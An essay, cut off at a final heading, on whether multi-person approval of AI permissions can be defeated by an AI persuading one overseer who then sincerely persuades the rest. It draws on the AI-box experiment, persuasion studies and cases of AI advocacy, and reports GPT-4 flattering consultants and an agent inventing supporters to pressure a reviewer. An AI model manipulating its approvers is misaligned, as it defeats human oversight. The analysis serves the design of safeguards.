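# When One Persuaded Overseer Persuades the Others: How an AI's Case Could Spread Through the People Who Must Approve It

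## Approval by several people, and the route through one of them

Multi-person approval is a control that allows an action only after two or more people have agreed to it. Armed forces use it for nuclear weapons, banks for large payments, and software companies for code changes. A company that builds AI systems can use it for decisions about those systems, such as whether one may run without supervision. The people deciding then face an unusual difficulty, because the system whose powers they are discussing can talk to them and may argue well. The usual defence of the control is that persuading several people is much harder than persuading one. That is probably true if the AI has to persuade each of them itself, but it is much less clear if the AI can persuade one person, who then honestly believes the case and goes on to persuade the rest.

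Here, an *overseer* is a person whose job includes checking an AI system or deciding what it may do. An *approver* is an overseer whose consent counts towards a particular decision. The *first convert* is the first approver whom the AI persuades and who then argues its case to the others. Recent risk analyses, such as Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues' *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), describe manipulation of AI companies' staff as a neglected threat.

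### What a second person adds

In a bank with dual authorisation, the clerk who enters a large payment cannot release it; a second employee must check and release it. Under code review, a colleague must read and approve a programmer's change before it enters the shared code. The second person catches honest mistakes and makes dishonesty harder, since a thief on the staff needs an accomplice.

The rules for nuclear weapons are the strictest version. In American missile silos, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, a launch takes two keys, set too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed. Distance between keys only guarantees two pairs of hands, though, and the U.S. Air Force asks for more than that in its instruction on the subject. Each member of a two-person team must hold a certificate of personal reliability, know the safety requirements of the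 task, and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. Somebody who stands in the room without understanding the work does not count. The Department of Defense went further and kept some people out of the pair altogether. One directive barred anyone with "Sigma 14" access, which covers information on how a person might defeat a weapon's protections against unauthorised use, from any two-person team that could reach a weapon. (The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) has since replaced that directive.)

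U.S. Air Force doctrine lists the two-person rule alongside permissive action links, which are locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters an authorised code. Unlike the lock, the two-person rule depends entirely on what the second person believes about the act, so it matters a great deal where that belief came from.

How much protection several approvers add depends on whether they are *independent*, meaning that one's error makes another's no more likely. Suppose that each of three approvers would wrongly agree to one bad request in ten. If they are independent, all three will wrongly agree to only one in a thousand. But if all three rely on the same misleading summary, or if two of them always follow the third, they may all wrongly agree to nearly one in ten, and the extra approvals add almost no protection.

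In a nuclear crew, the second officer checks the first against a written procedure that neither can alter, so the first officer's eloquence doesn't change what the second must check. Approvers deciding whether an AI system should have wider permissions rarely have anything comparable. They have to judge whether the evidence is good enough and whether the benefit justifies the risk, and it is proper to consider a colleague's arguments on such questions. One approver can therefore persuade another while both follow the procedure.

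### Three approvers and two routes

Suppose a company has an AI system that writes software. The system can read the company's code and propose changes, but a person must approve each change. Someone proposes letting the system put its own changes into use and start large jobs on the company's computers without asking. Three people must agree. Amara leads the team that works with the system every day, Ben runs security, and Chiara is responsible for the safety tests. The company uses a *unanimity rule*, under which a single refusal blocks the proposal. Under a *k-of-n rule*, the consent of at least k of the n members is enough, so two of these three could approve the proposal if k were 2. Suppose also that they should refuse because the system would misuse the permissions, and that examining the evidence carefully would give them grounds to refuse.

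One route is *direct persuasion* of all three, in which the AI itself persuades each approver, with no human in between. The AI needs access to each of them and has to succeed three times, because a single failure blocks the proposal. Chiara will want to talk about test results and Ben about what happens if an intruder gets the system's credentials, so an argument that satisfies one of them may not satisfy the other. Each conversation also gives somebody another chance to notice something odd. If the AI tells Ben one thing and Chiara another, they may find out when they talk to each other.

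In the other route, the system persuades only Amara, perhaps over weeks of ordinary work. She writes the proposal, brings it to the meeting and answers the objections. Ben has worked with her for six years and has watched her turn down weaker proposals than this one. He hears a careful colleague explaining why she changed her mind, not an AI system asking for more access, and he agrees. Chiara now has two colleagues to disagree with, where a week earlier she had none. Ben may never have exchanged a word with the system, in which case a rule that kept him away from the terminal would not have helped him.

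The route through Amara can still fail, and it isn't always the easier one. She may agree in private without campaigning for the system's case. If she does campaign, she may argue badly, or Ben or Chiara may spot a flaw she missed. The route depends mostly on her colleagues' trust in her, and without it the system has gained only one of the three votes it needs. The odds of each route depend on how often such things happen. But three consents can rest on one person's examination of the evidence, and the minutes of the meeting won't show whether they do.

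### The argument over the AI box

A game had people arguing about this long before any company faced such a decision. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, twice ran the AI-box experiment. One person plays an AI that can communicate only by text, and another plays a gatekeeper who has the sole power to release it and has resolved not to. They talk for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played the AI and would have had to pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper held out, but both gatekeepers let him out. The players keep what they said secret, and Yudkowsky calls the results strictly anecdotal.

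The rules Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game allow only one gatekeeper, who may not consult friends during the game or make the AI argue before a simulated committee. But his list of variants for others to try includes a committee whose members may free the AI only when they all act together. In that variant, the AI can talk secretly with any member, who can then report the conversation to the others, truthfully or falsely. This is close to the position of Amara, Ben and Chiara. Yudkowsky said he didn't have time to run anything so complicated.

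An obvious objection to the game is that no sensible organisation would let one person decide whether to release the AI. In the forum post *AI in a box*, Arepo (2011) proposed several gatekeepers who could talk with the AI only as a group and release it only by unanimous agreement. Ideally they would hold fervent and opposed beliefs: a firm religious believer and a confirmed atheist, someone who expects AI to wipe out the world and someone who expects it to solve our problems. An appeal to one member's convictions should then fail on the others. In effect, Arepo sought independence by choosing people who would make different mistakes. Arepo also recognised that a real AI might manage to communicate with one or two of the gatekeepers in code, but wrote little about what the gatekeepers tell each other afterwards.

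The clearest early statement of the route through one person comes from LessWrong, a forum for discussion of reasoning and AI risk. On 21 January 2013 a member posted an account of playing the AI in Yudkowsky's game and losing. By the end of that year this player had won three games and lost three, so single gatekeepers did not always give way. One commenter on the post objected that security-minded people would not consider the set-up competent. The commenter argued that anyone who believes an AI is dangerous and persuasive should, at a minimum, have several people present whenever someone talks to it and release it only if a significant number of them agree, because a group of mutually suspicious people is much harder to convince than one person.

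The commenter accolade thought that this sounded right, but asked whether there was any evidence for it and listed ways it could theoretically fail. Several concern the number of people. Each extra person is another target with their own weaknesses, and if the most competent candidate would have been the sole gatekeeper, adding others lowers the average competence. These points are weaker under a unanimity rule, because a strong gatekeeper can still block approval no matter how weak the others are. A weak gatekeeper becomes a danger only if he can affect the strong one's judgement. Accolade also described how that could happen. The machine could "convince the weakest link first" and then use that person as an ally in persuading the rest, and a gatekeeper who is strong against a computer might be weak against fellow humans.

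Another commenter dismissed adding people for a different reason, comparing it to making a five-inch fence half an inch higher, because to a sufficiently powerful AI a group of humans is just several interacting copies of the same brain areas. The original proposer conceded that such an AI would probably escape from a competent box too, but thought that "half an inch" understated the benefit by orders of magnitude. When accolade asked for evidence, the proposer answered that the idea came from security practices known to work, and that vetting people beforehand and relieving anyone who seems to be becoming persuaded are vital parts of those practices.

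The fence argument and accolade's argument are easy to run together, and I think the difference matters for anyone who designs a committee.

The fence argument and accolade's argument are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. The fence argument depends on shared weaknesses. If the same words work on every human brain, three approvers will fail together even in separate rooms. A committee as mixed as Arepo's is a reasonable answer to that, at least against an AI that falls short of godlike. accolade's argument holds even if Amara, Ben and Chiara are vulnerable to entirely different things. The AI has to find only what works on Amara, as long as the other two ordinarily believe a colleague they respect. It also doesn't have to be superintelligent, only able to persuade one well-placed person. However, accolade offered this as a conjecture, and nobody in the exchange had data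 on how often it would work.

The comparison with prisons is probably the best argument for the other side. In an undated thread on a games forum, one poster observed that plenty of prisoners presumably argue for their release but very few get out this way, because a jailer is part of a system with rules, checks and sanctions. Byzantine Laser added in *The AI Box Experiment* that a cell-block guard who wants to help a prisoner still has to sneak him past the front-door guard, who has much less interest in helping. Byzantine Laser suspected that the AI's success rate would drop sharply with several researchers, especially with three or more, and suggested that people who have little or no contact with the AI should control its links to the outside world.

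This is a good design against a guard who acts in secret. Amara, however, openly argues that her colleague should give his approval, and because he has had no contact with the AI, he has little to set against her account. The three approvers are also more like a parole board than jailers, because they have the authority to say yes and are supposed to respond to reasons. *The AI Box Box* makes a related proposal, that people should decide on an AI's release as legislatures do, in large groups that take their time and debate. Debate puts a bad argument in front of more critics, but it also lets a convinced member try to persuade more people.

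### The sincere convert and the accomplice

An approver might push an AI's case without believing it. Dassanayake and colleagues distinguish incentives, which include bribes and threats, from persuasion and from deception, and note that some employees may become passionate advocates for a system entirely in good faith. The important difference for a committee is that an advocate who was bribed or threatened has something to hide, unlike one who believes the case.

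An approver who has been bribed or coerced has to hide the real reason for approving and give colleagues another. So does a knowing accomplice, who understands that the system will misuse its permissions and wants it to have them anyway. This deception leaves something an investigator could find, such as money, a story that changes between tellings, or a frightened person who would be relieved to confess. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion imagined an AI that plays several gatekeepers against each other by threatening to punish all but the one who frees it. That might work, but every gatekeeper who heard the threat would have something alarming to report.

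Amara has nothing of the kind. If asked, she will truthfully say that nobody has paid or threatened her and that she is loyal to the company. She may volunteer that the system changed her mind, and offer to share the conversations. A loyalty check will find no problem because she is loyal. She is mistaken about one question, and staff vetting mostly looks for debts, divided allegiances and erratic behaviour. Penalties don't deter her either, since she believes she is doing her job well.

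She is a sincere convert because she believes what she says, whatever the AI did to convince her. If it lied to her, she is repeating a falsehood in good faith, so even if Ben is good at telling when a colleague is lying, he has no lie to detect. But a convert who meets resistance may start hiding inconvenient results from her colleagues because she is sure of the conclusion.

The harder problem is that an approver who changes her mind because the evidence is good looks just like Amara to her colleagues, equally open about it and equally convinced. If a company treated every change of mind in the system's favour as a security breach, the answer would always be no and it would have no use for approvers. Ben and Chiara have to examine the evidence for the permissions themselves, because deciding whether Amara is honest won't settle the matter. They may feel they don't need to, partly because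 she is honest.

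## How an AI can win a first advocate: experiments and cases

For Amara to argue an AI's case to her colleagues in the meeting, the AI has to change her mind, and she has to care enough about the result to speak up. Experiments on changing minds now involve tens of thousands of people. There is much less evidence on what people do once convinced, and most of it concerns a few people who ended up in the news.

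### What one conversation does

The largest experiment is about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. Compared with a control group who had no such conversation, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, moved opinion by nearly 12 points on average.

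Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and talking with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than reading one by GPT-4.5. When participants in the first experiment were contacted again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

They also tried eight sets of instructions, based on different theories of persuasion. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. In another technique, the model drafted at least twelve replies at every turn, a second model predicted how much each would change the participant's belief, and the participant saw the reply predicted to change it most. This took a small open-source model from about 6 points to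 about 9, roughly level with an earlier version of GPT-4o, so a system doesn't have to be among the largest to be persuasive.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added surprisingly little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the participant's own explanation of it, and trained others on nine further facts such as age and party. The gain averaged 0.4 points and never exceeded one. The earlier argument was that an AI has only to find what works on Amara. If the same facts work on nearly everybody, the AI may not need to know much about her, and Arepo's committee of people with opposed beliefs gives less protection than it seems to. But a starting opinion and a few demographic details describe a person only crudely. Someone who has worked alongside a system for weeks has told it far more, including which objections she takes seriously, and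 nobody in these experiments was in that position.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* the same month, reported experiments around real elections. Before the American presidential election of 2024, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100 (summarised by Vargiu and Nai, 2025, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*), and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Most Americans already had a firm opinion of both candidates, which helps explain why the effect was small next to 12 points. On a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs, which fewer people had thought about, the effects reached double figures.

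The Canadian and Polish experiments asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. Canadians whose chatbot argued for Mark Carney were about 8 percentage points more likely to choose him than those whose chatbot argued for his rival, Pierre Poilievre. Facts mattered here too. The pro-Poilievre model raised his stated vote by 7.2 points when it could use evidence, but by only 2.5 points when it was instructed not to. An approver judging new permissions for an AI system is probably more like a voter facing an unfamiliar ballot question than one deciding about Trump, because she has no lifelong allegiance on the matter and expects to decide it on evidence.

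All of these people knew they were talking to an AI, and according to Nature Asia (2025), the participants in the *Nature* experiments knew it would try to persuade them. The warning didn't make them immune. However, a referee in the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) worried that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments. The referee also pointed out that nobody had measured real behaviour, such as turning out to vote.

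### AI against people who persuade for a living

None of this shows that an AI is more persuasive than a capable human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The team publicly registered its plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

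In the first three experiments, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals, had a text conversation with an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. Participants in the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world debating champions, and most were offered cash prizes of up to £1,000.

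| Human persuaders | Advantages they had | Opinion shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | Four days' notice, about three hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Three weeks' notice, about eight paid hours of research, choice of issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |
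| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice, typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's effect was therefore about 13 points. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of humans. The share who switched sides is more useful for a committee than the point shift, because approvers vote yes or no, and one who moved from 20 to 33 would still be opposed.

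The researchers then tried to help the humans by bringing 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Coaching raised their average effect by one point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led by about four points.

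The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limit, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, who were among the best-prepared in the world. This is likely because it could fit in less information, making about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across the thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. That is a correlation between averages, and Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether each claim adds a little, whether more claims make it more likely that one will persuade, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

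The findings on accuracy are worse for anyone whose job is checking. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the listener felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Checking wasn't the participants' job, and an approver can look up a claim before she votes. However, these results suggest that her sense of whether the system is being honest will be little help in spotting false claims.

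The fourth experiment measured actual donations. After a conversation about Save the Children with an AI or a professional canvasser, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026 the team asked participants in the first three experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months. The team hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, but it is the longest so far. The changes of opinion still fade too slowly to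 reassure a committee, because a first convert only has to hold her new opinion until the vote, which may be next week, and she can talk to the system again on the morning of the meeting.

### What nobody has tested

In these experiments, the experts did the persuading, and the people they tried to persuade were ordinary members of online survey panels. So "AI out-persuades expert humans" does not mean that AI persuades experts. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI system with the wrong aims might try to influence people who audit AI systems, but they didn't recruit any auditors. The closest proxy in their data is how much participants already knew about the issue. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among those who knew less and still 5.4 points among those who knew more. But a well-informed survey participant has far less expertise than Ben, who has spent years thinking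 about what happens when an intruder gets a password.

The stakes were also tiny. Changing a number on a scale has no real consequences, and the most anyone could give away was a pound. Amara would be signing off on something that could go badly wrong, so she might check more, ask for time, or consult somebody. But she could also feel pressure to approve if refusing would delay a project that her whole team depends on.

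The experiments used single conversations, or a few sessions on different issues. Hackenburg and colleagues list as unknown whether weeks of talk about the same question would strengthen the effect, maintain it or irritate people. An AI system also builds a track record with the people it works with. It may have been right about many small things before it is wrong about the permissions, and none of these experiments reproduces the trust that such a record can create.

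Unlike the participants, an approver has reason to be suspicious because the system is arguing about its own powers. That suspicion may make the system less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased. Having an interest in the answer isn't the same as being politically biased, but Amara could reasonably discount what the system tells her for a similar reason.

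The persuaders and their listeners were also strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. If it doesn't, Amara might be better than the AI at persuading Ben, which would make her more valuable to it. But these experiments ended when the participant answered the last question, and nobody set out to measure whether those who changed their minds tried to persuade anyone else.

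### Consultants who questioned the machine

Unlike the survey participants, an approver has a duty to resist persuasion. The closest study of professionals in that position comes from Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues, who followed consultants at the Boston Consulting Group working with GPT-4. Walsh describes the study in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and examined what happened when the consultants tried to check the model's suggestions by asking for justification or pointing out problems.

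When a consultant pushed back, GPT-4 argued harder. It first produced more statistics and analysis to support its original answer. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, complimented the consultant and gave assurances about its effort and openness, but did not change its conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its partnership with the consultant. It would admit an error but call it minor, or tell the consultant "You are correct in your assessment" and carry on as before. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

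The study shows in detail what the model did but much less about how it affected the consultants, and Walsh doesn't say how many gave in. Even the number of participants is unclear from the published summaries. Walsh gives 72, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. The larger figure may count everyone who did the task and the smaller one only those who challenged the model. Downes, a critic of the study, objects that it used a model from 2023 and doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. The model's age is a fair complaint, though newer models may either concede mistakes more readily or defend them better. If the problem had no right answer, some of what looks like stubbornness was ordinary disagreement, like a business student defending a reasonable analysis against a sceptical professor.

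An experiment with a measured outcome suggests something similar. In it, 228 experienced evaluators judged nearly 50 entries to an innovation challenge at MIT. Some had no AI help, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject the entry, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a second-hand summary, reports that an explanation could make a recommendation more persuasive without making the evaluators' decisions more accurate, as measured against the judgements of four human experts. The evaluators' task resembled an approver's, since they had to read a case, look at the reasons and say yes or no.

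Exchanges like the consultants' may matter even more because they prepare a first convert to answer her colleagues. Suppose Amara does her job properly and puts every objection she can think of to the system. If it replies fluently to each one, she arrives at the meeting with answers to most of what Ben and Chiara are likely to ask. She will also remember, correctly, that she pushed hard. Her colleagues may take that as proof of careful checking, although every answer came from the system she was checking. This is a guess, because the consultants worked on their own recommendations and had no committee to convince.

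GPT-4 also had nothing to gain from the choice of a clothing brand. It defended an answer it had already given, which requires neither a plan nor a preferred outcome. This makes the cases in which real people have taken up an AI's cause harder to interpret, because a person can become a determined advocate for an AI that wasn't trying to recruit one.

### Blake Lemoine at Google

Blake Lemoine comes closest to Amara's position, because his job included checking an AI system. He was an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In autumn 2021 he began talking with LaMDA, a language model Google was developing, to see whether it would produce discriminatory or hateful speech. He came to believe it was a person. Nitasha Tiku reported this in *The Washington Post* in June 2022, and Lemoine published his own account and an edited transcript online.

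In April 2022 he tried to convince Google executives with a document entitled "Is LaMDA Sentient?". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president, and Jen Gennai, who led the company's work on responsible innovation, investigated his claims and rejected them. Lemoine invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of a congressional committee. Google put him on leave. Before he lost access to his account, he wrote to a mailing list of about 200 people at the company that LaMDA was sentient and asked them to look after it while he was away. Tiku reported that nobody replied. One colleague had helped him interview the model and present the evidence, but none of the decision-makers he approached is known to have been persuaded. Google dismissed him that July.

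It is doubtful that LaMDA sought any of this. Lemoine told *Wired* that it had asked him to get it a lawyer. But in his own transcript, Lemoine suggests the goal himself. He says he assumes that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient and asks whether that's true, and it agrees enthusiastically. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said this was because she had treated it like a robot and so got a robot's answer. Another explanation is that LaMDA's answers matched what the person talking to it seemed to expect. If so, Lemoine was sincerely convinced by a system that had no settled position of its own.

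His failure is probably less reassuring for people who design committees than it seems. He was making an extraordinary claim to people who knew the technology and could examine the system themselves. He also told Tiku that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, which was unlikely to persuade engineers. Amara, by contrast, would be asking her colleagues for something routine, based on the kind of evidence they normally accept.

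### The campaign for GPT-4o

Many more people campaigned for GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and users protested at once. Some missed its help with creative work, and others said they had lost something like a friend. They addressed the company directly, in public, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised within about a day to bring the model back for paying subscribers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users campaigned again, with petitions, but the company went ahead with the retirement.

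Unlike Lemoine, these users changed a company's decision, at least for six months, but they did it as customers. OpenAI explained that some subscribers needed more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. That explanation doesn't suggest that anyone at the company had accepted an argument the model made. Altman wrote at the time that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology.

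Attachment to an AI and persuasion by it can lead to the same petition. A user who loves talking to GPT-4o has her own reason to want it back, and even if she has the model draft her appeal, she has chosen the aim. Persuasion by an AI that seeks the outcome would mean that the model had convinced her to adopt a goal she didn't have before, and the campaign provides no good evidence of that. The distinction matters less to the people an advocate lobbies, because an approver who is fond of a system may fight for it as hard as one it has persuaded, and may find arguments for it without any prompting.

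### The "spiral" posts

A case closer to recruitment appeared on internet forums in 2025. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a LessWrong post by Adele Lopez from that September, describes users whose chatbots, most often GPT-4o, had taken on mystical personas that often talked about spirals and recursion. The users posted manifestos on the chatbots' behalf, argued for AI rights, and shared texts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. At least some of the AI-written material included requests that readers pass it on.

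They approached strangers, mainly on Reddit and similar sites, and sometimes addressed other AI systems. It's much harder to say whether they won anyone over. The forums filled up with people who held similar beliefs, but many of them seem to have arrived with a persona of their own, after long private conversations with a chatbot. Nobody can reliably tell from public posts whether another user convinced someone, or whether that person came looking for company or was playing along. Lopez worked from the posts, so she had first-hand evidence of what people wrote but not of how their beliefs began. "Parasitic" is her interpretation. Texts that include requests to copy them will spread further than texts that don't, whether or not anything behind them intends it.

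The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, shows more clearly how one person gets drawn in, because reporters could read his conversations. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in *The New York Times* in August 2025 that he spent about 300 hours over three weeks with ChatGPT, which told him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with dangerous implications for computer security. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him. His experience looks much like the consultants', except that it went on for weeks and we know that he believed what ChatGPT told him.

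With the chatbot's encouragement, he wrote to security specialists and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. Hardly anyone answered. Friends he kept informed shared his excitement for a while. They may have taken some notice because they knew him, but the professionals were also much better placed to recognise bad mathematics. He gave up the belief after a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, told him the idea was almost certainly false.

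### A complete chain

An AI agent can also invent supporters instead of winning over a real one. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that did this to pressure a human reviewer, who refused.

No documented case shows an AI system persuading one member of a group whose consent it needed, and that member then persuading the others. Lemoine had the right kind of job, but he convinced nobody with the power to decide. The GPT-4o campaigners got a decision reversed from outside, as customers. The spiral posters and Brooks had no approving group to persuade.

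The absence of a known case is weaker evidence that none has occurred than it would be for bank fraud, where missing money prompts an investigation. Lemoine's story reached the newspapers because his colleagues turned him down and he went public. If they had agreed with him about a smaller matter, such as whether LaMDA was ready for a wider trial, the record would show an engineer's recommendation and a few signatures. Companies rarely publish how they reach such decisions, and a committee that had approved something on such a recommendation would have no reason to think anything unusual had happened.

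## What a colleague's voice adds to an AI's argument

Suppose the AI system writes a two-page case for its new permissions. Ben could read it on his screen, knowing where it came from, or hear Amara make the same points in a meeting. Even with identical arguments, he would have different reasons to believe them if they came from Amara. He has known her for years, the permissions wouldn't be hers, and she has changed her mind, which may suggest to him that the evidence is strong. He may not even know that the points came from the system. No experiment seems to have compared an AI and a trusted colleague making the same case to the same kind of listener, but psychologists have studied most of these differences separately, in experiments dating back to 1951.

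### Trusted and distrusted sources

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students short articles on four topical questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some booklets credited an article to a source that most students trusted, and others credited the same text to one they didn't. The submarine article was credited either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% rated trustworthy.

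Articles under a trusted name changed opinions in a net 23% of cases (moves towards the article's conclusion minus moves away from it), compared with 6.6% under a distrusted name. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, so they evidently understood the distrusted articles without accepting them. The gap varied by topic. The net change was 36 percentage points higher under Oppenheimer's name than under *Pravda*'s, but on the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist's name was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine's.

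These figures come from only 61 students. The study also had no neutral source for comparison, so Hovland and Weiss couldn't tell whether a trusted name makes an argument more persuasive or a distrusted one makes it less so. If the effect comes mostly from distrust, hearing the argument from Amara adds little unless Ben already distrusts the system.

Four weeks later the gap had closed, with net change down to about 12% for the trusted sources and up to about 14% for the distrusted ones. Amara's reputation should therefore matter most if the committee votes soon after hearing her. Unlike the students, though, Ben will keep seeing his source every day.

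### Arguing against expectation

A speaker's credibility also depends on whether listeners can explain away what she says. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a 1978 test of this by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken. Participants read about a western town whose main company was polluting a river, where a lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of strict environmental measures. Some readers learned that he had previously sided with environmental groups, and others that he had sided with industry. His audience also varied, from company workers to environmentalists and people who depended on tourism.

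When readers could predict the lawyer's speech from his background, they thought him sincere but assumed he had a slanted view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. When they could predict it from his audience, they suspected he was telling people what they wanted to hear, which is a reporting bias. Both suspicions made him less persuasive than when he argued against expectation. Listeners are more inclined to conclude that the facts explain a speaker's position when nothing about the speaker or the occasion does.

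An AI system that argues for its own permissions fails this test badly, because anyone can think of a reason for it to do so other than the evidence. Ben would pass easily if he made the same argument, because people expect a head of security to refuse. Amara is somewhere in between, because she has turned down weaker proposals but her team would work faster with this one. Wood also mentions limited access to information as a source of knowledge bias, which would apply to Amara if most of what she knows about the system's behaviour comes from the system.

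The effect isn't universal. Wood cites earlier studies that failed to find it, and she predicted that listeners would attribute a position to bias if it was too far from their own, no matter who argued for it.

### The convert as speaker

A convert also argues against expectation, in her case by contradicting a position she once held. Levine and Valle (1975), in *The convert as a credible communicator*, had people judge a message against alcohol whose author was either a former alcoholic or a lifelong teetotaller. They rated the former alcoholic's message as more persuasive, even with identical wording. Ratings rose further when he wrote in the first person, and when he had once drunk far more than the reader did. These ratings measure how persuasive the message seemed, which may differ from how much it changed anyone's mind. A former alcoholic also knows things about drinking that a teetotaller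 doesn't, so his experience may have impressed readers more than his conversion.

Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019), in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, tried to find out why converts persuade. People who change sides in public have something to lose by it, so listeners may trust them. Or an account of the change may make the argument itself seem stronger. The researchers showed 727 American adults one of three videos of Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who had campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops and later came to support them. In one video, he listed the benefits of the crops. In another, about equally long, he listed his old beliefs, called them myths and set out his current ones. In the third and longest, he also explained how he had changed his mind. He had noticed that he accepted the science on climate change but rejected it on GM crops, and he then read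 the research.

Compared with the plain list of benefits, both conversion videos raised viewers' ratings of the arguments by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. Lynas's perceived credibility hardly changed, rising 0.02 points with the short video and 0.13 with the long one, neither clearly different from zero. Lyons and colleagues also estimated how much the arguments' perceived strength and Lynas's credibility each contributed to the change in viewers' attitudes to GM food. Perceived strength contributed 0.15 on the attitude scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and credibility about 0.01. They conclude that the videos changed attitudes by making the arguments seem stronger, and they treat credibility as having no effect. The interval they print for credibility in the long video narrowly excludes zero, but this hardly matters for an estimate of 0.01.

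The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the conversion, though. In both conversion videos Lynas also raised and answered objections, which tends to strengthen a case whoever makes it. No group watched him answer the objections without saying he had once believed them. Viewers also gave their own attitudes before they rated the arguments, so some may have rated them highly because they already agreed. And 54% of the people who saw the plain list said Lynas had changed his mind, which could have hidden part of any gain in his credibility.

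If the finding holds, Amara's change of mind adds less to the system's case than it seems to, because Ben would be persuaded by hearing his own objections raised and answered, which the system could do in writing. But the finding may not apply to Ben, because he has seen Amara's judgement for six years, while Lynas was a stranger to nearly everyone who watched him.

Such a record may help a machine more than a human speaker. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people took advice from either a language model or a human who was trying to persuade them, and a record of helpful advice made only the model more persuasive. Those records covered just a handful of questions, however, so they are a poor stand-in for six years in the same office. The experiments also suggest that a sincere convert like Amara, who believes what she says, has an edge over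 an accomplice. Human persuaders did no better overall when they argued for the answer they had first given themselves, but they did worst with false claims that they believed to be false.

### Taking the AI's name off

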